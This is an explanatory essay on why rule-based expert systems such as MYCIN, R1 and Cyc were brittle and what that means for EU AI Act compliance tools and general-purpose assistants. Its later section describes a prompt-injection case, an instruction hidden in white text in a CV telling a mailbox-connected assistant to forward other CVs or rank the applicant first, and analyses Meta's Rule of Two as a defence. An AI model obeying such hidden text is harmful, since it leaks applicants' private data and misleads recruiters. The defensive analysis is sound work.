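MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered the name of a bacterium it did not recognize, such as *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which scientists came to understand only after the program was finished. This was unhelpful but safe. The cholera case was dangerous because MYCIN accepted the input and gave a recommendation that nothing distinguished from a good one.

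A program can easily check whether a word is on its list, but to check whether a case is within its competence, it needs a description of that competence. Bobrow and colleagues observe that systems like MYCIN often lack one. Such a description is hard to write because the rule writers would have to anticipate the kinds of situation they had failed to think of. Certainty factors can't replace it, because they measure how well the evidence supports a conclusion assuming the rules are adequate. A doctor could be entirely certain that the cholera bacterium is present and still receive a useless recommendation.

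How much a program's lack of common sense matters depends on the user. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without it, provided that the doctor had some and understood the program's limits. A doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for advice. The specialists he consulted disagreed about whether the program should be sold to doctors. Some had no objection if it could be kept up to date with new discoveries, while others thought it unfit for anything but experiments because it had no way to detect its own limits. MYCIN never went into routine use.

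### Getting knowledge out of experts

Asking experts for the missing rules can make an expert system less brittle, but it is slow, as the history of R1 shows. The first prototype had about 250 rules and configured simple orders correctly, and McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, because special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

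The experts remembered most of the special situations only when they saw the program get one wrong, and a single mistake often brought several related rules to mind. They insisted that they had explained everything about two parts of the task, so McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were mistaken, and his team later had to replace the procedures with rules.

R1's rules were still incomplete although it had passed a test on 50 orders. DEC expected it to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon afterwards, but between May and December 1980 DEC staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of them. The reports divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about components, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and complaints where R1 was right after all. The first three groups were faults in R1's own data or rules, so about a quarter of all orders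 revealed such a fault. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had until then processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

MYCIN's developers built a second program, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors trace such gaps. In an example from *Knowledge Based Systems*, a doctor notices that MYCIN has wrongly listed the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, and the doctor confirms that it is correct. But the rule applies only when the bacterium's family is unknown, and the doctor thinks MYCIN should have been able to identify the family. TEIRESIAS then displays the rules that could have identified it. These are also correct, and none of them should have applied to this patient. The error therefore comes from a missing rule, which was revealed only by this patient's case.

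Experts may also misdescribe what they do. *Knowledge Based Systems* cites a comparison by Michalski and Chilausky of two programs for diagnosing plant diseases. One used rules an expert had stated, and the other used rules an algorithm had derived from examples. The derived rules gave better diagnoses, and the expert agreed that they were better than his own. In other fields, experts differ from one another. The developers of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements of rock layers in oil wells, learned late in the project that their expert worked very differently from many of his colleagues.

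R1 could overcome these difficulties because similar orders kept coming in, and correcting each visible mistake improved the rules for later customers. A wider domain has more special situations, but each occurs less often, so the people writing the rules need to make more corrections and have fewer chances to discover them.

### Cyc

The Cyc project was the most ambitious attempt to make expert systems less brittle, and it did so by adding more rules. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. With enough of this knowledge, a medical program that had no specialised rule for a case could use general ones, such as that a person who loses a lot of water and does not replace it will die, and that medicine does not help a dead person.

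Lenat estimated early on that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and statements of fact, mostly written by hand, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Its builders also had to give up on making all of its knowledge consistent. For example, Dracula is a vampire in a novel, but vampires don't exist in biology. They therefore divided the knowledge into separate contexts and required consistency only within each.

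Cyc had some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help medical researchers search patient data. But it did not give ordinary software general common sense, and it is hard to tell how close it came. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who research common sense in AI, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. The number of rules is a poor measure of its progress, because it does not show how many are still missing.

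### The British Nationality Act as a program

The nearest ancestor of today's compliance tools is a program for determining who is British. Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London described it in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In plain words, the rule for the Act's opening provision is:

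```
IF   the person was born in the United Kingdom
AND  the birth took place after the Act came into force
AND  at that time the person's father or mother was a British
     citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom
THEN the person is a British citizen
```

Prolog uses backward chaining. To establish whether a girl called Anna is a citizen, the program may first have to establish whether her mother was a citizen when Anna was born, which it can do by applying the Act's rules to the mother. Statutes suit this method because their drafters have already written the knowledge down, much of it as conditions and consequences, and a lawyer can check each rule against the section it comes from.

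Missing facts cause trouble even here. The Act presumes that a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom meets the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog handles this provision easily because it can treat any statement it fails to prove as false. The law prescribes that assumption for the abandoned baby, but it would be a mistake for Anna. If the program has no record of her mother's nationality and does not prompt the user for it, it will treat the mother as not a citizen.

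The Imperial College team had picked a favourable statute. It was fairly self-contained, and when they began in 1983 it was so new that there were hardly any court decisions on it. The statute still contained terms that the rules could not fully define. Someone is "settled", for instance, only if they are "ordinarily resident", a phrase also found in other British laws. It took a ruling in the early 1980s from the House of Lords, then the highest court, to establish that young people who had come to Britain to study could be ordinarily resident for the purpose of student grants. An adult who applies for naturalisation must also be "of good character". The program could ask the user such questions, or assume an answer and state the assumption, but it could not settle them.

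### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why drafters cannot avoid such gaps. In his example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Its drafters could not foresee every combination of facts, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the sake of children who enjoy such toys. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how the meanings of general words leave their application to unforeseen cases undecided. When such a case arises, someone has to choose whether the rule applies.

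Unlike brittleness, open texture is a property of the law, not the software. Even a perfect translation of the park rule into code would not settle whether the toy car is allowed. Adding rules can help with known problems, but those rules also use general words. If the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the rule bans the toy car, but it also bans electric wheelchairs.

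The applicant ranker's rule has the same problem. Suppose a theatre uses the software to choose unpaid extras for a single performance. Point 4 of Annex III concerns employment and access to self-employment. A lawyer could argue either way about whether choosing the extras is "recruitment", so somebody has to give the program the answer.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. He asked whether the park rule would forbid patriots from putting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should apply to it. If Fuller is right, even an apparently clear match between a word and a case depends on the rule's purpose, which the program leaves out. Philip Leith made a related criticism of legal logic programs in 1986, arguing that a statute has no fixed meaning for a programmer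 to copy apart from how courts and officials interpret it.

These objections count against software meant to decide every case. Hart himself rejected the view that rules settle nothing, and thought they guide people well in the many ordinary cases. The value of a legal program therefore depends largely on how many of its cases are ordinary. The early signs for the EU AI Act were mixed, since appliedAI found many unclear cases in its study.

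### The managerial explanation

The explanation so far is that expert systems failed because of their rules, but Gill came to a different conclusion about commercial systems in *Early Expert Systems* (1995). He traced a large group of applications from a 1987 catalogue by telephone and gathered details about each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

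Most of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic targets. They fell out of use mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept them, the company could not keep their developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

DEC's experience makes this plausible. Even R1 was nearly cancelled three times, according to Bobrow and colleagues, partly because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an expert from the start. When DEC took the program over from Carnegie Mellon University, most of the engineers in the new maintenance group had no background in AI. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) reports that they needed about a year and much help from the university. Xerox's prototype for repairing computer disks ended after its developers paused for three months, because in that time the company replaced the unreliable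 disk with one that was easy to repair.

Gill's findings are compatible with McCarthy's because the two men studied different things. The catalogue behind Gill's survey listed systems already in commercial use, most of which had narrow tasks. The survey therefore explains why useful programs fell out of use within their domains, but not how they would have performed outside them. Some of the managerial causes Gill found also have technical roots. Losing a developer hurts a company more if nobody else understands the rules, and maintenance is a heavy burden when about half the rules change every year, as *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports of XCON.

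### What carries over to compliance rules

Some of the old difficulties are milder for a compliance tool. Its developers do not have to extract the EU AI Act from anyone's memory, because the text is public. They still need experts for the judgements behind the inputs, and, as with R1, some of the relevant questions emerge only from examples. Few people would think to ask who chooses the qualifications in a job description before seeing the Commission's two contrasting programs.

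The law can also make a closed vocabulary legitimate. The Act defines the high-risk category by two routes, so a system that falls under neither is not high-risk, provided the facts on the form are right. This reasoning works only for deciding which legal duties apply. No legislator can limit the ways a system might cause harm, so when a tool that lists hazards returns an empty list, it may mean only that its developers did not think of the right hazard, just as a doctor cannot conclude that a patient is healthy because none of MYCIN's rules applies.

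Compliance tools are worse off than the old expert systems because their users may be less able to catch bad answers. MYCIN's users were doctors, who could be expected to notice that a cholera patient needed fluids. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may use a free compliance checker because it has no lawyer, so nobody there may notice that an answer is absurd.

Compliance tools also get much weaker feedback than R1 did. R1's mistakes came to light when a technician could not assemble a computer, and the maintenance group could then correct the rule. If a compliance tool wrongly returns "not high-risk" for the ranker, the ranker keeps working and its customers stay satisfied. The mistake may surface only when a rejected applicant complains or a regulator investigates, and no regulator is yet enforcing the high-risk rules for recruitment. For now, a tool's developers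 have to look for its mistakes themselves, which would require testing it on borderline and unfamiliar products as well as obvious ones. Neither the MYCIN trial nor the three demonstrations of the AIRO and VAIR ontologies covered that range of cases.

A closed vocabulary is the hardest to preserve of the conditions that let expert systems work. DEC's customers could order only what was in the catalogue, and an applicant ranker does little except rank applicants, but a general assistant accepts any task its user can describe.

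## What can a rule say about a system with no fixed purpose?

Suppose a hiring manager without an applicant ranker pastes the four hundred CVs into a general assistant and asks it to rank the candidates by fit. The assistant returns a numbered list much like the ranker's, and the people near the bottom are just as unlikely to get an interview.

The ranker's vendor enters "recruitment" as the purpose, so a compliance tool returns "high-risk". The same field is much harder to fill in for the assistant's provider, whose product drafts emails, debugs code and answers questions. According to the European Commission, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The provider also has to settle the intended purpose before the product goes on the market, perhaps years before the manager types the request.

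### One assistant, many purposes

The European Commission's worked examples for recruitment all describe single-task tools. The table presents some of them as requests the manager might make to the same assistant in one week.

| Request to the assistant | The Commission's view of a tool made only for this |
|---|---|
| Promote the company as a good place to work, without mentioning a vacancy | Outside the recruitment category |
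| Thank each applicant by name for applying | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Organise the CVs into a searchable database | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Search professional networking sites for possible candidates | High-risk |
| Score applicants' written answers and rank them | High-risk |
| Answer a new employee's questions about company policy | Outside the recruitment category |

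The same operation can be high-risk in one use and not in another. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a job description and suggests changes to the CV is not high-risk, because the candidate starts and controls the process. A recruiter's tool that compares the same two documents to score the candidate is high-risk. A general-purpose assistant receives a CV, a job description and a question in both cases, so a list of its capabilities could not distinguish the two uses.

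The difficulty is deciding which purposes to list for a system. Once they are listed, a rule can easily test whether they include recruitment. For the Commission, it makes no difference whether evaluating people is a system's only purpose or one of several.

### Every feasible use, or only the advertised ones

A cautious provider could list everything the assistant can feasibly do, including ranking job applicants, grading essays, estimating whether someone will repay a loan and helping a judge research the law. Annex III covers uses of all these kinds. Any other capable assistant can do the same things, so the rule would label nearly all of them high-risk, and the label would no longer separate products that need close attention from products that don't. On a literal reading, a firm that used its assistant only to draft emails would be using a high-risk system. The provider would also have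 to assess the risks of hiring, lending and teaching without knowing which customers used the assistant for any of these things.

In a related case, the European Commission does not treat software for evaluating contract bids as high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person. The exemption ends, however, if the software in effect selects the person instead of the proposal.

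Alternatively, the provider could list only the uses it advertises. This list is short, and anyone can check it against the company's website. But if the provider advertises only help with writing and analysis, recruitment is not on the list and the rule returns "not high-risk", even while the manager is working through the ranking. This approach also rewards vagueness, because a provider could know that many customers screen CVs with its assistant and avoid the label by never advertising that use.

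### The draft test for general systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 contain a test that lies between these two policies. In plain words, it is:

```
IF   the provider presents the system as useful across
     many contexts and functions
AND  its materials do not consistently limit the system's use
     or exclude high-risk uses
THEN the intended purpose includes high-risk uses,
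     and the system is high-risk
```

The relevant materials are the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the provider's materials promote the excluded use.

Three imaginary providers show how the test works. The first advertises its assistant for "any task at work" and sets no limits, so the assistant is high-risk. The second bans hiring decisions in its terms of service, but its website features a recruiter who uses the assistant to screen CVs in minutes, so that assistant is high-risk too. The third repeats a clear ban on hiring decisions in its contracts, help pages and advertisements, which keeps recruitment out of the intended purpose. To avoid the high-risk label entirely, it would have to do the same for the high-risk uses in the other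 seven areas of Annex III.

This rule is better than either list. A provider can't escape the label through vagueness, because a vague description triggers the rule, and a provider that actually restricts its product can avoid the label. But the provider can no longer just look up the input. Someone has to read all the materials and judge whether the limits are consistent, and one new customer story on the website could change the answer.

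A programmer must also choose how to read the Commission's statement that the test will apply "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This could be a third condition, or it could merely describe the clearest cases. If it is a condition, the provider of a broadly marketed assistant could still argue that nobody would have expected a given use, but that argument may fail under the other reading.

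Foreseeability has the opposite effect elsewhere in the Act, which has a separate category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Any provider of a general assistant can foresee that managers will use it to rank applicants. Under the draft test, the same ranking is part of the intended purpose if the provider's documents set no limits, but it is a misuse if they exclude it everywhere.

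A developer who writes this test into a compliance tool should mark it as provisional. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. None appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

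### Whose purpose counts?

Lawyers disagree about who sets the purpose of a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper argues in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that the user defines the intended purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot by deciding what it is for, and so may take on a provider's obligations. On this view, the manager's employer determines the entry in the form, which is "recruitment".

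The Act's definition does not fit this view well, because it refers to the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a short checklist for companies, likewise refers to the purpose "as specified by the provider". DLA Piper's practical conclusion could still be right, because a user can become a provider under Article 25 of the Act.

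Besides putting its own name on a high-risk system, a user, distributor or other third party can become a provider in two ways, according to the European Commission:

- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result. This expressly includes general-purpose systems.

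It is unclear whether the manager's request changes the assistant's intended purpose. One could argue that it does, because the assistant had no hiring purpose until the employer gave it one, and someone ought to be responsible for how it treats the applicants. But the request changes neither the product nor the provider's documents, and under the Act, those documents determine the intended purpose. The case for a change is stronger if the human resources department saves a set of instructions as a "hiring helper" and shares it with every manager, since the helper has its own purpose.

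Classifying the helper then requires deciding whether it is a new system or just a way of using the old one. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes this as a common problem for companies, which have to establish where one AI system ends and another begins, and who is responsible for classifying each. The boundary is even harder to draw when systems are built from several cooperating agents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may help.

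Under Article 25, a user can become a provider by changing a system's purpose only if the system was not already high-risk. Under the draft test for general systems, whether a general assistant was already high-risk depends on what its provider has published.

| What the assistant's provider publishes | Status before the manager's request, under the draft | Who has the provider's duties for the ranking? |
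|---|---|---|
| "For any task", with no limits | High-risk | The assistant's provider |
| Hiring banned in the terms, but promoted on the website | High-risk | The assistant's provider |
| All high-risk uses clearly excluded everywhere | Not high-risk | Possibly the employer, if the request changes the purpose |

The second row is less certain than it looks because "has not been classified as high-risk" could refer to the provider's own classification or to the correct one. The provider in that row probably believes that the ban in its terms is sufficient and has classified the assistant as not high-risk. If the phrase refers to the provider's own classification, a provider's mistake could leave its customers with a provider's obligations.

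An employer in the last row would need to document the data, testing and accuracy of a model that another company built, a similar difficulty to that of the ranking company that could not fill in its suppliers' cards. In the first two rows, the duties fall on a provider that has never seen the CVs or the job description. DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but also as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. These two readings conflict because the presumption puts the burden on the assistant's provider before any user has directed anything.

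### How often is the classification unclear?

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) found that 40 per cent of company AI systems were hard to classify. appliedAI took its 106 examples from public sources, covering ten business functions such as marketing and accounting. It judged them against the three EU institutions' drafts and proposed amendments, the latest from November 2022. The high-risk share could be between 18 and 58 per cent, depending on how the unclear cases are classified, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

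These figures are weak evidence about general assistants. Each example described one AI system for solving one business problem, so the doubts were mostly about the law's wording rather than an unknown use. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. One doubt was whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police. Official guidance can help with this kind of open texture. In its draft guidance, the European Commission now answers the question with the example of an accounting firm, which it considers to be acting on its own behalf.

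The final Act also differs from the drafts. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not account for the exceptions in Article 6(3). Some systems that the analysis classified as high-risk might now qualify for an exception, although the exceptions also add new questions that people can disagree about.

A newer and larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applies the final Act to 628 German AI start-ups. The institute collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product materials. A language model helped to classify the uses, legal experts reviewed the results, and the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 start-ups (11 per cent), either because information was missing or because the risk level depended on how customers would use the product.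 High-risk start-ups made up 25 per cent of the other 559.

The two shares of unclear cases, 40 and 11 per cent, are not comparable because one study counted systems and the other counted companies. Classifying a company by its riskiest use can hide doubts about its other products. A start-up that sells one clearly high-risk tool and three doubtful ones, for example, may appear only as high-risk.

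Both studies also relied on public descriptions of what the products were for, which for a general product cover little more than the advertised uses. In the newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe found high-risk obligations for only 12 per cent of the 111 start-ups that work with generative AI. The institute finished this work before the Commission published its draft guidelines. Under the draft test, a broad assistant sold without consistent limits would be high-risk even if the start-up's website never mentions recruitment or lending. It is unknown how many of the 111 start-ups sell such an assistant, so there is still no good estimate of how often a general system's purpose is in doubt.

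### Criteria that presuppose a risk assessment

Even when the purpose is clear, some of the remaining criteria are so abstract that, as with safety components, nobody can apply them without first assessing the risk. For example, the European Commission considers software that targets job advertisements high-risk, even without profiling, if it "can lead to a risk of discrimination" or meaningfully affects who gets access to jobs. Someone has to study the software's likely effects to tell whether it meets either condition. But the Act requires a risk assessment only for high-risk systems, so a provider may need some of the assessment's results before it knows whether it has to do one.

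General assistants make this worse because a small change in a request can change the effect. Suppose the manager asks for a three-line summary of each CV instead of a ranking. The Commission accepts that software showing an unaltered employment history may fall outside the category, while a profile of someone's competences that affects the shortlist falls inside it. A summary is somewhere in between. It leaves things out, and how much this matters depends on whether the manager then reads the full CVs.

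DLA Piper makes a similar point about "material influence" on a decision. Tools marketed as mere support can still drive the outcome, especially if a company uses them at scale or to filter candidates early. The classification may therefore depend on how people use the tool. A vendor of recruitment software can at least ask its customers about this, but the assistant's provider may not know that any of its customers recruit. The Commission's yearly review of the uses in Annex III does not solve this, because a better list of uses would not show the provider how managers treat a summary.

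### Can contracts and product limits restore a purpose?

A provider might reply that it can narrow a general assistant's purpose through contracts and technical limits. The European Commission's draft leaves room for this if the provider describes the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

A consistent ban on high-risk uses gives the rule a definite value to test, but it may lose the provider a lot of business. DLA Piper observes that many providers market their general products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III. To avoid the high-risk label, a provider would have to stop selling to these customers, or at least stop telling them what the assistant could do for them.

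The ban also changes the legal position more than the outcome for applicants. If the manager ignores it, the ranking becomes a misuse and the duties may pass to the employer, but the four hundred applicants are ranked in the same order as before. A contract can therefore help determine which duties apply and to whom, but it does little to narrow down what could go wrong unless customers read and obey it.

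The provider could stop the ranking itself through limits in the product, such as making the assistant refuse to rank job applicants. If the assistant refused only explicit requests, the manager could get much the same result by asking for a table of applicants' skills and years of experience, sorted by how well they match the advertisement. If it refused every request that involved a CV and a job description, it would turn away candidates who wanted help with their own applications, a use the Commission places outside the category. To tell these requests apart, the assistant would have to work out who is asking and what they will do with the answer. This is the original classification problem, except that the assistant has the actual request, which the provider did not have when it filled in the form.

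The reply is most convincing when the provider sells a separate product for hiring. A recruiters' edition with its own instructions, tests and sales material has as definite a purpose as the applicant ranker and is just as easy to classify under the recruitment rule. But the provider still sells the general edition and has to leave hiring out of everything it publishes about that edition. A manager who already pays for the general edition has little reason to buy the recruiters' edition.

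Under Article 80 of the Act, public authorities may examine whether a provider has classified its system correctly and order it to fix the problem if it has not. According to the European Commission, they can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Officials can find a misleading sales page much more easily than they can find out what managers type into a chat window.

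The employer is in a better position than the provider or the authorities, because it knows what it is using the assistant for. If the manager filled in a compliance form just before pasting in the CVs, the purpose would be "recruitment", and the rule would work as it does for the ranker. But the manager would first have to realise that this request needs a form, when yesterday's request for help with an email, made to the same assistant, did not.

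## Can rules catch hazards that come from combinations?

Suppose the manager does fill in the form correctly, entering "recruitment" as the purpose. The employer has also connected the assistant to the recruitment mailbox so that it can collect CVs, look up earlier applicants and write to candidates. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, to forward every other CV in the mailbox to an outside address. Recruiters won't notice the instruction, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

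An AI assistant that reads documents from strangers, searches private files and sends email can leak those files. Office software often has one of these abilities, but the leak requires all three. This is an interaction hazard, meaning one that no attribute produces alone, so a tool that checks attributes one at a time would find nothing wrong with the assistant.

People who build compliance vocabularies know that hazards can come from combinations. Golpayegani and colleagues, for example, take their definition of a risk source from an international standard, which says that a source can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". Rules can also express combinations, as the recruitment rule does with a purpose, profiling and four exceptions. It is less clear whether rule writers can find the combinations that create hazards.

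### Counting the combinations

The VAIR vocabulary lists 118 purposes, 11 domains, 32 capabilities and 17 kinds of people whom a system can affect. If every system had exactly one entry of each type, there would be 118 × 11 × 32 × 17 = 706,112 possible descriptions. The table shows how long an expert would need to review various sets of combinations at one minute per combination.

| Combinations to review | Number | Time at one minute each |
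|---|---|---|
| Pairs of capabilities | 496 | About 8 hours |
| Triples of capabilities | 4,960 | About 83 hours |
| One purpose, domain, capability and kind of person | 706,112 | About seven working years |
| Every possible set of the 32 capabilities | About 4.3 billion | More than 8,000 years without a break |

A general assistant has many purposes and capabilities at once, so even the third row leaves out most of the ways to describe it.

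One rule can cover many cases, so these numbers do not prove that rules are hopeless. A rule that tests only whether the purpose is recruitment applies to 11 × 32 × 17 = 5,984 of the 706,112 descriptions. Many of the other descriptions make no sense, such as a system that detects cheating in exams for border control. The possible orders for R1 multiplied in a similar way, yet R1 configured most of the orders it received with several hundred rules.

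Interactions that nobody has described are harder to catch. Someone has to realise that a combination is dangerous before they can write a rule for it, and the vocabulary needs a term for each of its parts. Golpayegani and colleagues considered an exhaustive vocabulary impractical, partly because many interested groups would have to agree on it, and they included the terms that their own compliance tasks needed. If a vocabulary has no term for reading text written by strangers, an expert could review all 4,960 triples of capabilities and still miss the mailbox leak.

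### A rule for a known combination

Once people understand an interaction, a short rule can be very effective. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a security rule for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues describe agents as differing from a language model on its own in that they break a goal into steps, use outside tools such as databases and browsers, and carry out intermediate steps without a person approving each one.

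The hidden line in the CV is an example of prompt injection, in which text that an agent processes makes it ignore its instructions or do something unauthorised. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Its rule therefore limits the damage instead of trying to recognise the attack. In plain words:

```
IF   the agent can receive text from untrusted sources
AND  it can reach private data or sensitive systems
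AND  it can send information out or change something
     outside the conversation
     all within one session
THEN it must not work without supervision
```

In a new session, the agent starts again with none of the earlier text in its memory. The agent is allowed to have any two of the properties, so the employer can block the leak by removing or controlling whichever one it needs least.

| Properties the assistant keeps | What the employer changes | Why the leak fails |
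|---|---|---|
| Private data and sending | The assistant receives documents only from trusted senders | The hidden line never reaches it |
| Untrusted text and sending | The assistant loses access to the mailbox and applicant records | It has nothing private to forward |
| Untrusted text and private data | A person approves every outgoing message | The recruiter can stop the message |

Only the last option is practical for hiring, because applicants are mostly strangers and their CVs are private. Meta applies the same approach to a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's personal details. A person must confirm each booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it has put together itself, because an attacker could get it to include private details in an address and so send them to the attacker's website.

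Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, the rule does not depend on the wording of the hidden line, so it also works against attacks that nobody has invented yet. This shows that a rule about attributes can cover an unlimited number of cases when its author has found the right attributes.

### What the Rule of Two misses

*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), on the website Conffab, describes a diagram of the rule that labels each pair of properties "Safe" and all three together "Danger". Meta is more cautious, saying that the rule prevents only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and that an agent may still give misleading answers.

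In hiring, a misleading answer may be the main danger. An applicant could hide an instruction in their CV telling the assistant to rank it first. The assistant can produce the ranking without sending anything or changing any record, so the rule allows it to do so unsupervised. The recruiter then receives a list with the wrong person at the top, and a better candidate loses an interview.

Meta also lists agents' own mistakes, invented facts and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule does not solve. For example, an assistant that needs to read applicants' records might also have permission to delete them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. An entry such as "access to applicant records: yes" does not record which actions are authorised.

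Human approval can also fail. Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it, as a recruiter with two hundred messages to approve in a morning easily could.

The inputs need judgement too. Meta's example of a trustworthy sender is a close friend, but an attacker may have taken over the friend's email account. The order of events also matters. An agent is allowed to browse the web and then switch permanently to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate when it switches. A form that records "yes" for all three properties would flag this agent even though it never has all three at once.

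Meta wrote its rule for what it calls a "known risk", and it credits two earlier ideas, a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser and the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". The rule is therefore good evidence that people can generalise from a hazard they understand to many unfamiliar systems, but not that they could have found the dangerous combination of three by studying a list of attributes.

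### Rules that interfere with each other

Interactions between the rules themselves also cause trouble. Supporters of expert systems often argued that rules were modular, so that a programmer could add or remove one without touching the others. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out that this claim mixes syntactic modularity, which means that the program still runs after a rule is added or deleted, with semantic modularity, which means that the remaining rules are still as true as before. Rules have syntactic modularity by design, but they showed that rules with degrees of certainty rarely have semantic modularity.

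Their example uses three urns. Urn 1 contains one white ball and one black ball, urn 2 contains two white balls, and urn 3 contains two black balls. Someone hands you one of the urns at random. You draw a ball without looking inside, note its colour and put it back. MYCIN's method would attach a single certainty factor to the rule "if the ball is black, then it is urn 1".

| Earlier draws | Chance of urn 1 before the black ball | Chance of urn 1 after it | Certainty factor needed |
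|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One white ball | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

If the black ball comes first, it rules out urn 2 and makes urn 3 more likely, but the chance of urn 1 stays the same. If a white ball comes first, it rules out urn 3, so the black ball then proves that you have urn 1. The rule, the evidence and the initial chance are identical in both rows, but the certainty factor has to be 0 in one and 1 in the other.

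The calculation uses a ratio, λ, which is the probability of a black ball if you have urn 1 divided by its probability if you don't. When λ is at least 1, one formula that fits MYCIN's way of combining evidence is:

> certainty factor = (λ − 1) / λ

On the first draw, both probabilities are 1/2, so λ is 1 and the factor is 0. After a white ball, the only alternative to urn 1 is urn 2, which has no black balls, so the second probability is 0, λ is infinite and the factor is 1. A single fixed factor works only if earlier evidence changes neither probability. Heckerman and Horvitz report that this condition fails whenever there are more than two possible answers, only one of them can be true, and several pieces of evidence bear on them.

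Suppose a tool grades risk as low, medium or high, and its developer gives each attribute a fixed weight for or against a grade such as "medium". The weights will be wrong for some combinations of attributes, however carefully an expert chose them. The ability to send email, for example, should count for much more when the assistant can also read private files.

The developer can fix the problem by writing a separate rule for each combination, but each added yes-or-no clue can double the number of rules. Heckerman and Horvitz's 1987 companion paper, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gives the example of a man whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. If he has heard no other news, the call supports a burglary with a certainty factor of 0.8. If the radio has just reported an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm,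 the factor falls to 0.1. Accounting for whether it is 1 April, when the neighbour may be joking, doubles the number of rules. Ten such clues could require 1,024 rules.

Heckerman and Horvitz preferred belief networks, diagrams of how facts influence one another, with probabilities attached. In the network for this story, 1 April affects only the phone call, so an expert only has to revise the call's probabilities. This makes maintenance much easier when each fact has few direct causes. But an expert still has to draw the connections, so a belief network can't reveal an influence that nobody has thought of.

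Rules without degrees of certainty largely escape this problem. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, whatever else one learns about them. Many legal rules seem to work this way because they give a yes-or-no answer. But the argument that such rules are modular depends on new information never overturning a conclusion, and legal exceptions do overturn conclusions. For example, the general recruitment rule classifies a program that checks applicants' professional licences as high-risk, but Article 6(3) reverses that result. Anyone who adds an exception must therefore rewrite the general rule or make sure that the program applies the two in the right order. This is manageable for the law because a lawyer can find the exceptions in the text, but no text lists all the ways one hazard can change another.

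### Working back from the harm

Safety engineers have long known that checking parts separately can miss dangers in the whole. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an older method, they work out how each component might fail and what the effects would be. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but not AI, because it leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole. The mailbox leak fits this criticism because the mail program delivers the message correctly and the search finds the right files, so an engineer who tested either one alone would find no defect.

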